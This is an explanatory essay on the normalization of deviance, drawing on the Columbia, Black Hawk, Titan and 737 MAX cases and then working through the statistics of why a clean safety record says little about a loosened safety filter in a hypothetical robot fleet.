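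1. The organization had a standard before the departures began.
2. It departed from that standard repeatedly.
3. The departures did no visible harm.
4. As a result, people began to judge later departures against a weaker standard.

AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes much the same sequence.

The fourth condition separates normalization from ordinary rule-breaking. If a haulage firm's drivers exceed their legal hours every week, and its managers know this is wrong and hope nobody checks, the firm meets the first three conditions but has not normalized the violation. Normalization changes the standard people actually use, though the written one may stay the same.

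Four well-known cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Case | Earlier standard | Repeated departures | No visible harm | Standard moved as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Black Hawk helicopters, 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In practice, without any decision |
| Titan, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes | Few in service | Partly | Mostly during design |

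### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat shield on the left wing, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*.

NASA's original specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, apart from material that normally wears away in the heat. The heat shield had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling from a table. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reports that no mission ever met the debris requirements. NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles after the first flight in 1981. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and shuttles returned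 with an average of 143 dents in their tiles.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank. NASA's rules had a category for such events, the in-flight anomaly, and engineers had to solve any problem in that category before the next launch or prove it harmless. The table shows how NASA handled the four ramp losses it noticed before Columbia's last flight.

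| Flight | Foam loss | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly; NASA repaired the tiles and closed it without documenting any fix for the foam |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five holes, the largest reaching into the ramp | Anomaly; engineers made vent holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two anomalies; one office called the damage an accepted risk, another called foam loss no safety issue |
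| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | No anomaly; managers asked for a study, due after the next launch |

After STS-112, NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an anomaly, but managers declined. At the readiness review for the next flight, on 31 October 2002, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that the ramp's design had not changed, although it had. Headquarters safety staff estimated a 99% chance that the same area would shed no foam. They counted only the 61 flights since the last loss they knew of, and treated the left and right ramps alike, even though nobody had ever seen the right one shed foam. One loss among 122 ramps would give almost exactly their figure. The board counted seven losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, in 72 flights with adequate pictures, a rate of nearly 10%.

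The reviewers accepted the risk, and the deadline for the study then slipped past Columbia's launch. Because the STS-112 loss was not officially an anomaly, nobody had to discuss it at Columbia's review, much as the O-ring constraint had dropped out of Challenger's.

An earlier flight shows how far the working standard had moved. In December 1988, on the second mission after Challenger, debris from a booster struck Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage by camera on the second day. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie beneath the missing tile and may have prevented a burn-through. On the second day of Columbia's 2003 flight, engineers learned that foam debris had struck the shuttle, but managers declined to request pictures of the wing in orbit. The chair of the mission management team repeatedly described foam as a maintenance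 matter.

Columbia therefore meets the four conditions well, with a complication in the third. The foam did visible harm on every flight, but NASA could repair the damage between flights, so managers came to count it as a cost in time and money. After heavy tile damage in 1997, engineers tried to reduce the shedding by changing the foam over nine flights. They closed the anomaly when the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". According to the board, this was merely the level of earlier years, so the engineers had aimed only to return to damage that NASA was already used to.

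The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explicitly adopted Vaughan's term. In its chapter on safety organization, it also found a "pattern of acceptance" of foam problems without enough engineering to justify it. But Vaughan helped write the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the board's agreement with the theory is not independent confirmation. The dated slides and anomaly records are better evidence, because NASA produced most of them before the accident for other purposes.

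### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, the pilots of two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a US radar aircraft had been in radio contact with both the fighters and the helicopters but did not intervene.

Written rules should have prevented this. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopters routinely went in first. Helicopter crews were supposed to change their radio frequency and electronic identification code when they entered the zone, but they kept the ones they used outside it. The operation had run for about three years without a shootdown of this kind.

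Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organizations, used the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to develop the idea of *practical drift*, the slow departure of people's actual practice from approved procedures. In his account, planners first write strict rules for a worst case in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so the rules seem excessive. Each unit then adjusts its work to its own tasks, which works well as long as the units stay apart. Eventually a situation brings them together, and each acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

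The first three conditions hold, but the fourth holds in a different way than at NASA. Shuttle managers reviewed the damage, signed documents and compared each new case with the last. In Iraq, using the wrong code became standard practice without anyone deciding that it should, and the helicopter crews appear not to have known that a separate code applied inside the zone. So a search for waivers and signed exceptions, which would have found the drift at NASA, would have missed much of it in Iraq.

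### Titan

The Titan submersible imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. OceanGate, its builder and operator, had made the hull from carbon fibre, for which no recognized submersible standard existed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), OceanGate's own original target was a hull that could make 10,000 dives to as deep as 6,000 metres with a safety factor of 2.25, meaning it would not fail until 13,500 metres.

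Most of that margin was gone before a paying passenger reached the wreck of the Titanic. For the hull that later imploded, a stress analysis predicted failure at about 7,500 metres, a safety factor of 1.95 at the wreck's depth of 3,840 metres. But the first one-third-scale model imploded at 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped the test of the second at 2,500 because sensors showed it was about to fail. The company then changed the manufacturing method, built the full-size hull and tested it to 4,200 metres, because the front dome could not safely go deeper. That test demonstrated a margin of about 9% over the depth of the wreck, but it did not establish how strong the hull was or how many dives it would last.

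Slow drift does not explain these decisions. OceanGate gave up its original target during design, after bad test results as well as good ones. Slow drift also fits poorly with how the company handled an earlier hull, which cracked in 2019. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition and lost his job shortly afterwards, but the company cancelled the expedition and eventually scrapped the hull.

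The later dives look more like normalization. Titan reached the wreck's depth 13 times in 2021 and 2022. At the end of one of these dives, number 80, people inside and on the surface heard a loud bang. The chief executive, Stockton Rush, attributed it to the submersible shifting in its frame, the BBC reported, but the sensor data later pointed to layers of the hull separating. According to the NTSB, Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan completed three more deep dives that month, which may have seemed to confirm that the hull was sound.

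OceanGate's warning system had a weakness that made this easier. Sensors counted small cracking sounds during each dive. The pilot received a yellow warning at 30 sounds and a red one, which required an abort, at 50. The company had based these levels on recordings from hulls that had already cracked or failed. The count restarted with each dive and left out sounds at the surface. The NTSB concluded that the hull was probably damaged after Titan had surfaced from dive 80, in which case the bang would not have counted. OceanGate never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the US Coast Guard's 2025 report.

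Vaughan described conscientious people following procedures, which does not fit OceanGate as a whole. The Maritime Executive reported that the Coast Guard found wide gaps between the company's written safety protocols and its practice, and asserted that Rush had tried to misrepresent Titan as indestructible. The Coast Guard would have recommended a criminal referral if Rush had survived. OceanGate was also warned early, when David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, reported visible flaws in the first hull in January 2018. The company dismissed him within days. "I knew that hull would fail," he later testified, according to 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. The NTSB's probable cause, an inadequate engineering process, explains more of what happened than drift does.

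### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing gave the program much more control over the horizontal tail during development. In the first design it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a second kind of sensor, measuring acceleration, also showed an extreme manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended the program to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the acceleration condition.

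The aircraft lost safety margin in small steps that each had a technical reason, but this happened before any airline flew it. Boeing had no long series of uneventful violations in service to give it false reassurance, so the explanation fits less well here than in the other cases. Poor hazard analysis and commercial pressure to avoid new pilot training explain more of what happened.

A few later events come closer to fitting the explanation. In 2017 Boeing learned that the warning that the angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It judged that safety was unaffected and left the repair for a later software update. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same malfunction. Its crew recovered, and the airline flew it again the next morning. After that crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime.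 It allowed flights to continue with new instructions to pilots while Boeing prepared a fix. The FAA knowingly tolerated a danger for a limited time after 189 people had died, which is nearly the reverse of the third condition.

### What the wider literature supports

These four cases are famous, so a more systematic collection might be more convincing. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and narrowed 147 papers to 33. Fourteen concern healthcare, nine energy and the process industries, and ten other fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting. The reviewers left out papers that discussed only the space shuttle, so the review is a fair check on whether the idea has spread to other fields.

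Sedlar and colleagues sorted the explanations in these papers into seven factors. Four are organizational: pressure to produce, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, and culture. The other three are a growing indifference to risk, a lack of bad consequences, and a weak response to early warnings. The examples are often mundane, such as clinicians disconnecting monitors before a patient has fully woken from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner, or firefighters skipping safety checks before entering a damaged building.

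Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but growing indifference to risk came up in only three of them, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. The reviewers suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals may keep such indifference hidden. It could also matter that, unlike surgeons, refinery workers endanger themselves as well as others when they take shortcuts.

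The review is weak evidence that normalization causes accidents, as its authors acknowledge. They classify 13 of the 33 papers as conceptual articles with no new data. Only about five draw on new interviews or direct observation, and most of the rest reanalyse accidents, legal claims or earlier studies. (The breakdown by type of evidence adds up to 34 papers instead of 33.) One person coded all the material, nobody graded the quality of the papers, and the resulting model is untested. The number of papers that mention a factor is a poor measure of how strongly it acts, particularly when so many of their authors had read Vaughan first.

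### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Nearly all this literature starts from a disaster and works backwards. Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024), in *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, call it a "seemingly universal truth" that early warning signs come to light after major accidents. Their examples include Challenger, Chernobyl and several English maternity scandals. But investigators seldom search the records of accident-free organizations as thoroughly. If 60% of all operators tolerated some long-standing departure from their own rules, and such departures had no effect on safety, investigators would still find one in about 60% of accidents.

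To answer this objection, researchers have to measure how often operators in general depart from procedure. Business aviation is an unusually good example. In May 2014 a Gulfstream jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people aboard, because the pilots had tried to take off with the flight controls locked. A routine check of the controls would have revealed the lock. Flight recorder data showed that the crew had skipped the full check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

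The National Business Aviation Association then examined 143,756 flights made by other business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Pilots had made only a partial check before 15.6% of them and no check before 2.0%. They had therefore skipped some or all of the check on more than one flight in six, and nearly all of those flights must have ended safely. The Bedford crew still skipped full checks far more often than usual, which suggests that investigators would not have found the same habit in just any crew. But one crew is a small sample, and the audit does not show whether the checks had become rarer over time.

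Clinical audits have the same limitation. In a 2010 review of 96 hospital studies, Vicki Erasmus and colleagues found that staff cleaned their hands on a median of 40% of the occasions when guidelines called for it. This gap between rule and practice is large and persistent, but it may have been there from the start, with no earlier period of good practice from which staff drifted.

Evidence of change over time is harder to find. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Robin Dillon and colleagues plotted the anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions. Reports became less frequent as successful flights accumulated before each of the two disasters. Dillon's team thought engineers had more likely stopped reporting familiar problems than solved them. The foam record supports this interpretation for at least one problem. However, researchers chose to study NASA because it had lost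 two shuttles.

### Whether hindsight creates the pattern

Anyone who knows that foam destroyed Columbia can pick the foam reports out of thousands of others and arrange them into a trend, but the people involved saw them one at a time, among many problems that looked more urgent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged this when it discussed Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette. A person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's managers did not think they were in that position.

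Two of the seven ramp losses, in 1992 and 1994, went unnoticed until the board asked NASA to go through its old pictures again. In October 2002, managers knew of four losses in 112 flights, which looks much less alarming than seven in the 72 flights with pictures. Part of that difference is NASA's fault, because nobody had allowed for the flights without pictures.

Hindsight can make a danger seem more obvious than it was, but it doesn't change what was written in a specification from the 1970s or the slides from a 2002 review. The claim that a standard moved rests on comparing such documents, which someone could have done before the accident. Feynman made this kind of comparison for the shuttle's turbine blades, which had not caused an accident. The argument is generally stronger when it relies on dated records than when it relies on what witnesses remember feeling.

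### An explanation for any outcome

The theory can also look impossible to refute, because its supporters can blame normalization when an organization with relaxed limits has an accident and say the accident is still to come when it doesn't. Rival theories can also explain the same facts. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) applies both normalization and groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts, to the two shuttle losses.

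This is a fair complaint about how people use the term, but less so about the definition. A case can fail the four conditions, and the 737 MAX largely does. The fourth condition also leads to predictions that a researcher could check in an organization that has had no accident. The theory predicts that as the clean record grows, reviewers will cite earlier departures more often and the original design less, and problems will move into milder categories without being fixed. If reviewers kept going back to the original requirement however long the clean record grew, that would count against the theory.

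### Drift that ends harmlessly

Most departures from a rule never lead to a disaster, and some improve on a bad rule, according to several papers in the review by Sedlar and colleagues. Shortcuts in oil and gas rarely cause serious accidents and often help meet targets, and clinicians sometimes skip a step to spare a patient discomfort.

Organizations can also correct their own deviations. OceanGate used to close Titan's front dome with only four of its 18 bolts so that people could get out faster after a dive. In June 2021 the submersible came down hard on the ship's deck with passengers inside, the bolts sheared and the dome fell off. Nobody was hurt, and from then on the company used all 18, according to the NTSB. The case meets all four conditions until the near miss, after which the company restored the standard.

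That correction depended on a failure everyone could see and survive. The bang on dive 80 was also a warning, but it was explained as harmless, and three more successful dives followed. The theory describes how a limit shifts, and the evidence for that is good in a few cases, especially the two shuttles. Accident reports can't be used to determine how often a shifted limit leads to harm, because they leave out organizations whose limits shifted without an accident. That would require audits of many operators over years, including those that never have an accident.

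## Why a clean record says little about a reduced margin

People who defend a loosened limit usually point out that nothing bad has happened since. On the night before Challenger's last launch, Mulloy cited 24 successful flights. Such a record is evidence, but its value depends on how often something tested the margin. Only a dangerous command from the planner tests a safety filter's margin, and such commands may be very rare.

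### An example fleet

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 4,000 hours a year each, and their planner issues one dangerous command per million robot-hours. The fleet works four million robot-hours a year, so the planner issues about four dangerous commands a year. A real operator would probably not know the rate of dangerous commands.

An injury requires both a dangerous command and a miss, so the expected number of injuries per year is four times the miss probability. At a miss probability of 0.1%, that is 0.004 injuries a year, or one every 250 years. If the company relaxes its limits until the miss probability reaches 10%, the expected number rises to 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years.

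When injuries happen independently at an average of m a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−m). The risk can therefore rise a hundredfold while most years still pass without an injury.

| Miss probability | Expected injuries per year | Chance of a year without injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 100% (filter off) | 4 | 2% |

Even with its filters off, the fleet would have a 72% chance of getting through any given month without hurting anyone.

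A clean year should change a reviewer's mind only slightly. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks miss probabilities of 0.1% and 10% are equally likely. A clean year is almost certain if the probability is 0.1% and 67% likely if it is 10%, so the reviewer's confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to about 60%.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows the filter's probability of missing a dangerous command. That probability may be much higher than the filter's error rate in ordinary operation, because the conditions that lead the planner to issue a dangerous command can also make the filter miss it. A worker half hidden behind a pallet, for example, is hard for both the planner and the filter's detector to see.

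The shuttle's seals show how large this effect can be. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of a review after the Challenger accident, reports that hot gas blew past the primary O-ring in 28.6% of field joints where the ring had eroded, but in only 1.5% of the others. The average over all field joints was about 3%, which badly understates the danger in a joint with an eroded ring.

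### The rule of three

If n independent trials, each with the same probability of failure p, produce no failures, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the probability of failure is below about 1% per trial.

For a filter's miss probability, n in the rule is the number of dangerous commands, because only those test whether the filter misses. The example fleet works four million hours a year, but its filters receive only about four dangerous commands in that time. The rule gives an upper limit of 75%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact limit is 53%. A clean year is therefore compatible with a filter that misses half of all dangerous commands. Showing that the miss probability is below 10% would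 take about 30 dangerous commands, or seven and a half years, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000, or 750 years.

Hours are a reasonable unit for measuring how often the whole system injures people. But one clean year shows only that the fleet causes fewer than about three injuries a year, and this limit is the same for a fleet of any size.

The clean record of the shuttle's backup seals also said little about their reliability. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 flights with six field joints each, or 138 joints in all. By the National Academies' definition, a primary ring failed when gas both eroded it and blew past it. That happened in only two of the field joints, and the backup ring held both times. Including the nozzle joints, the backup ring held all seven times the primary failed, but its failure rate could still have been as high as 35%.

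To illustrate the method, the National Academies also estimated the risk of a launch at 31°F. If an eroded backup ring had a 25% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one field joint was between 1% and 12%. The 25% was an assumption, because no backup ring had ever failed and too few had eroded to give a reliable rate.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe how the same problem could arise with aircraft that steer themselves along a runway. To free runways sooner in good weather, an operator might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline, or wait longer before switching off a faulty camera system. If no aircraft leaves the runway, nobody sees these changes as violations, and the added risk goes unnoticed. Their example target is that an aircraft leaves the runway at most once per million taxi operations. By the rule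 of three, supporting that target would take about three million operations in which no aircraft left the runway, all under the same limits.

Denney and Pai propose measuring each protective layer as well as counting accidents. For instance, an operator could count how often the camera system fails to disengage when it should. Such failures are more common than accidents, so they can reveal a weakened layer sooner.

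### Five small steps

Companies rarely raise a miss probability from 0.1% to 10% all at once. Suppose the example company does it in stages, loosening its limits every six months after reviewing its record. The fleet produces about two dangerous commands each half-year.

| Half-year | Miss probability | Expected injuries in the half-year | Chance of no injury so far, 1,000 robots | Chance of no injury so far, 10,000 robots |
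|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.006 | 99% | 92% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.02 | 97% | 76% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.06 | 92% | 42% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2 | 75% | 6% |

The third column is for a fleet of 1,000 robots, which has a 75% chance of finishing all five stages without an injury. When managers meet to approve the last and largest increase in risk, there is a 92% chance that the record in front of them shows two clean years.

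Most of that record provides no evidence about the setting they are about to approve. The filter received about eight dangerous commands in those two years, all under tighter limits than the new ones. Someone reviewing the company after the fifth stage might count ten million hours without an injury and think the current 10% setting is better tested than it is. Only the last two million of those hours were at that setting, and they included about two dangerous commands.

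A fleet ten times as large has only a 6% chance of staying clean through the five stages, because it produces ten times as many dangerous commands. Erosion should therefore show up sooner in a large fleet, which is an advantage over a space shuttle that flew a few times a year. But it shows up as injuries to people, and the larger fleet would cause about three on average over the two and a half years.

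### When one update affects every robot

So far we have treated the dangerous commands as independent, as if each robot made its own rare mistakes. But robots in a fleet often run the same planner, and a faulty software update can make many of them fail in the same way on the same day.

Suppose the 1,000 robots produce dangerous commands only after a faulty update, which happens once every ten years on average and causes 40 at once. The average is still four a year, and at a 10% miss probability the expected harm is still 0.4 injuries a year. But about nine years in ten now pass with no dangerous commands, so the record in those years would be just as clean with the filters off.

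On the day of the faulty update, the chance that the filters stop all 40 commands is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The company should expect four injuries. At the original miss probability of 0.1%, the chance of no injuries that day would have been 96%.

Shared failures also remove most of the advantage of a large fleet. A company with 10,000 robots doesn't necessarily release faulty updates more often, but each one would cause 400 dangerous commands instead of 40. If that company loosened its limits in the same five steps, it would have an 82% chance of still having a clean record, compared with 6% if the failures were independent. A faulty update at the 10% setting would then injure about 40 people.

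The filters may share weaknesses too. If all 40 commands arise in the same kind of situation, such as a person kneeling beside a robot, the filters might stop all of them or none. At a 10% miss probability, there would be a 90% chance of no injuries and a 10% chance of 40. The average is still four, but a day without injuries would be weak evidence that the filters are reliable, since the 40 stops would amount to one trial.

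### How people judge a near miss

A near miss could partly make up for having no accidents to learn from, because it shows how one might happen. But experiments suggest that people often take a near miss as a sign that they are safe.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and clearly higher than the one whose mission failed. Luck separated the near miss from the failure, so participants judged the manager more by the outcome than by the quality of the decisions.

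In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to take a risk with it. Dillon and Tinsley gave all of them data on failures and gave some an additional paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read the paragraph perceived less risk and made riskier choices.

When the size of a danger is uncertain, surviving it is some evidence that it is smaller than people feared, and this could be said in these participants' defense. But in *Close encounters*, a later article about natural disasters, Dillon attributes the effect mainly to a change in how dangerous the hazard seems, rather than to a new estimate of its likelihood. People can accept the same probability as before and still feel safer.

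Near misses can make experts less cautious too. Newswise reported on a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which both risk professionals and members of the public made choices about floods and hurricanes. Those who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance, or none, and were less willing to evacuate.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Dillon distinguishes *resilient* near misses, which people see as disasters they avoided, from *vulnerable* ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that resilient near misses encourage risk-taking, while vulnerable ones encourage precautions. The pattern held in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

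In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared how people responded to a coming hurricane after hearing about a harmless near miss, a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences, or no near miss. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. Hearing about it made them more optimistic in general, which accounted for part of the effect, but did not change their underlying willingness to take risks.

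Suppose a robot arm stops 10 centimetres from a worker's head. An operator can log this as a successful stop or as a near miss. Both are accurate, but logging it as a success makes it easier to approve a shorter protective distance without asking what would have happened if the worker had been walking faster. Feynman criticised shuttle managers for the same kind of judgement when they treated eroded seals that had held as evidence of strength.

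The evidence for this effect is fairly consistent, but much of it comes from the same small group of researchers and from hypothetical choices. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) tested it independently in *Near-losses in insurance markets* and got a mixed result. Near-losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when people had to anticipate what others would do, but not how individuals valued it on their own. Evidence from real hurricanes is also less clear-cut. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. That false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later the same year as Bertha.

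### Rare events learned from experience

Even without a near miss, people tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

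One of the six problems closely resembles the choice between a cautious filter and a loose one. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (3.2 points). Of those who read the probabilities, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by sampling.

Most of the students had stopped sampling early. They typically drew about 15 outcomes per problem, or about seven per button. A 10% event has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the loss less often than its probability would predict. All 12 chose the risky option, compared with only six of the other 13.

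Students also gave more weight to what they had seen last. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's samples in half and tried to predict the final choice from each half. The later half correctly predicted 75% of choices, and the earlier half 59%. If fleet managers behave similarly, an injury several years ago will influence them less than a recent quarter without incidents.

The gambles were small, at two cents a point, and "rare" meant a probability of up to 20%. But the main result has held up well. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a robust difference between learning from descriptions and learning from experience, though its size depended on the kind of problem.

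*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a dispute over whether people really discount rare events or have simply seen too few of them. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained after they had practically eliminated sampling error.

For a robot fleet, small samples alone would be enough to cause the problem. The students could have pressed the buttons more often, but a manager of the example fleet is limited to about four dangerous commands a year. At a 10% miss probability, even a manager who weighs experience perfectly has a two-in-three chance of seeing no injury in a year. Any psychological tendency to discount rare events would add to the problem.

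### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know more about a filter than its accident record, because they have tested the brakes, measured the sensors' errors and checked the calculations. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the record. It starts with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible miss probability is, and updates it as evidence arrives. But when evidence is scarce, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

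Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident, based on the engineering work, that the filter's miss probability is 0.1%. Having no particular view about the rest, the reviewer spreads the other 50% evenly over every value from 0.1% to 100%. If the filter then stops all ten of ten dangerous commands, the reviewer's confidence that the miss probability is at most 1% rises to 92%.

Ten clean trials convinced the reviewer more than they should have, because spreading belief evenly across the possible miss rates put most of the reviewer's doubt on terrible filters, such as ones that miss half of all dangerous commands. Ten clean trials easily rule those out. They do almost nothing to rule out a filter that misses 2%, but the reviewer had assigned very little belief to such filters.

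Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The reviewer states only the beliefs that evidence can support, and the method then finds the prior that fits them but gives the least favourable answer. Suppose the reviewer has confidence θ that the miss probability is no higher than ε, and wants to know whether it is at most a larger value b. In the worst case, a good filter has a miss probability of exactly ε and a bad one is only just above b, where it is hardest to detect. After n dangerous commands without a miss, the reviewer can claim a confidence of at least

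θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With θ at 50%, ε at 0.1% and b at 1%, ten clean trials raise confidence from 50% to only 52%. Reaching 95% takes 326 trials, or more than 80 years for the example fleet. A reviewer with strong enough engineering evidence to justify 90% confidence at the start needs only 83 trials, or about 21 years.

This method can delay a relaxation that is in fact safe, because it assumes that a filter is either excellent or just barely unacceptable, which few people believe. The answer also depends on θ, and a company that wants to loosen its limits has a reason to choose a high value. Finally, the formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the miss probability stays constant, so a reviewer who applies it to records from several settings will get a misleading result.

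### When a clean record is good evidence

A long clean record can be convincing if it contains enough trials. A fleet of 10,000 robots would produce about 40 dangerous commands a year, and at a 10% miss probability it would have only a 2% chance of a year without injury. If those commands were independent and the company changed nothing during the year, a clean year would be strong evidence that the miss probability was below 10%. It would be weak evidence that the probability was below 1%, because at 1% the fleet would still have a 67% chance of a clean year.

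The company must also be sure that it would have heard about any injury, and that the robots will keep working in similar places. A year of moving boxes in a warehouse closed to visitors rarely tests what the filter does when a child runs towards the robot.

Engineers can deliberately send dangerous commands to the filter, with a dummy in place of the person, instead of waiting for such commands to arise. If the filter stops all of 3,000 such commands in varied and independently chosen situations, the rule of three supports a miss probability below 0.1% for situations of that kind. Filter logs from normal operation can add trials if someone works out which stops prevented an injury and which were false.

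Regular checks matter as well, because a safeguard can fail long before anyone needs it. The National Academies give the example of a backup that crews check only on every third flight. It is in working order 99% of the time, but even then it fails in 5% of the cases where it is needed. The total chance of failure is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 5.95%. About a sixth of that comes from backups that had already broken without anyone noticing. A blocked camera on a robot could go unnoticed in the same way, and might even reduce the number of false stops.

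A planner update weakens the earlier evidence, even if the filter stays the same. The old record shows how well the filter handled the old planner's mistakes, and the new planner may make different ones.

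## What pushes safety limits in one direction

Engineers adjust safety filters for many reasons, some of which call for tighter limits. If tightening and loosening were equally common, the changes would roughly cancel out, but a small imbalance is enough to prevent that. Suppose a team changes a setting 100 times, always by the same amount, and loosens it 60% of the time. On average the setting ends up 20 steps looser, with a scatter of about 10 steps, so there is a 97% chance that it finishes looser than it began. After only ten changes, the average shift would be two steps and the scatter about three, so nobody could be sure of a trend.

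*Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), gives the best-known account of what causes such an imbalance.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries, which are economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Crossing the safety boundary can cause an accident. People have a lot of freedom inside this space because no procedure settles every detail of a job. They keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas.

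Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Precautions usually take both money and effort, so these two steady pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary.

A company can see its losses every quarter, and a worker can feel when a shift is too much, but usually nobody knows where the safety boundary is until someone crosses it. Several layers of protection make the boundary harder to find, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The boundary also moves, because how far one department can safely relax its precautions depends on what other departments have already relaxed.

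Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. The accident also depended on earlier decisions about loads, passenger numbers, time in port and the ship's transfer to a berth it did not suit. People in different parts of the company had made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see the combined effect. Something similar could happen in a robot cell if one team raised the arm's speed because the protective distance looked larger than necessary, while another shortened the distance because the arm had always been slow.

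Two later writers extended the model. Sidney Dekker argued in *Drift into Failure* (2011) that each step is small and sensible by the standards of the one before, and that the regulators and safety departments meant to prevent drift can drift too. René Amalberti, who studied aviation and hospitals, observed that drift often levels off at practices that break the rules but that everyone tolerates.

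Rasmussen relied heavily on accident investigations, so his model has the same bias as other work that starts from disasters. It also predicts only the direction in which work moves, not how fast.

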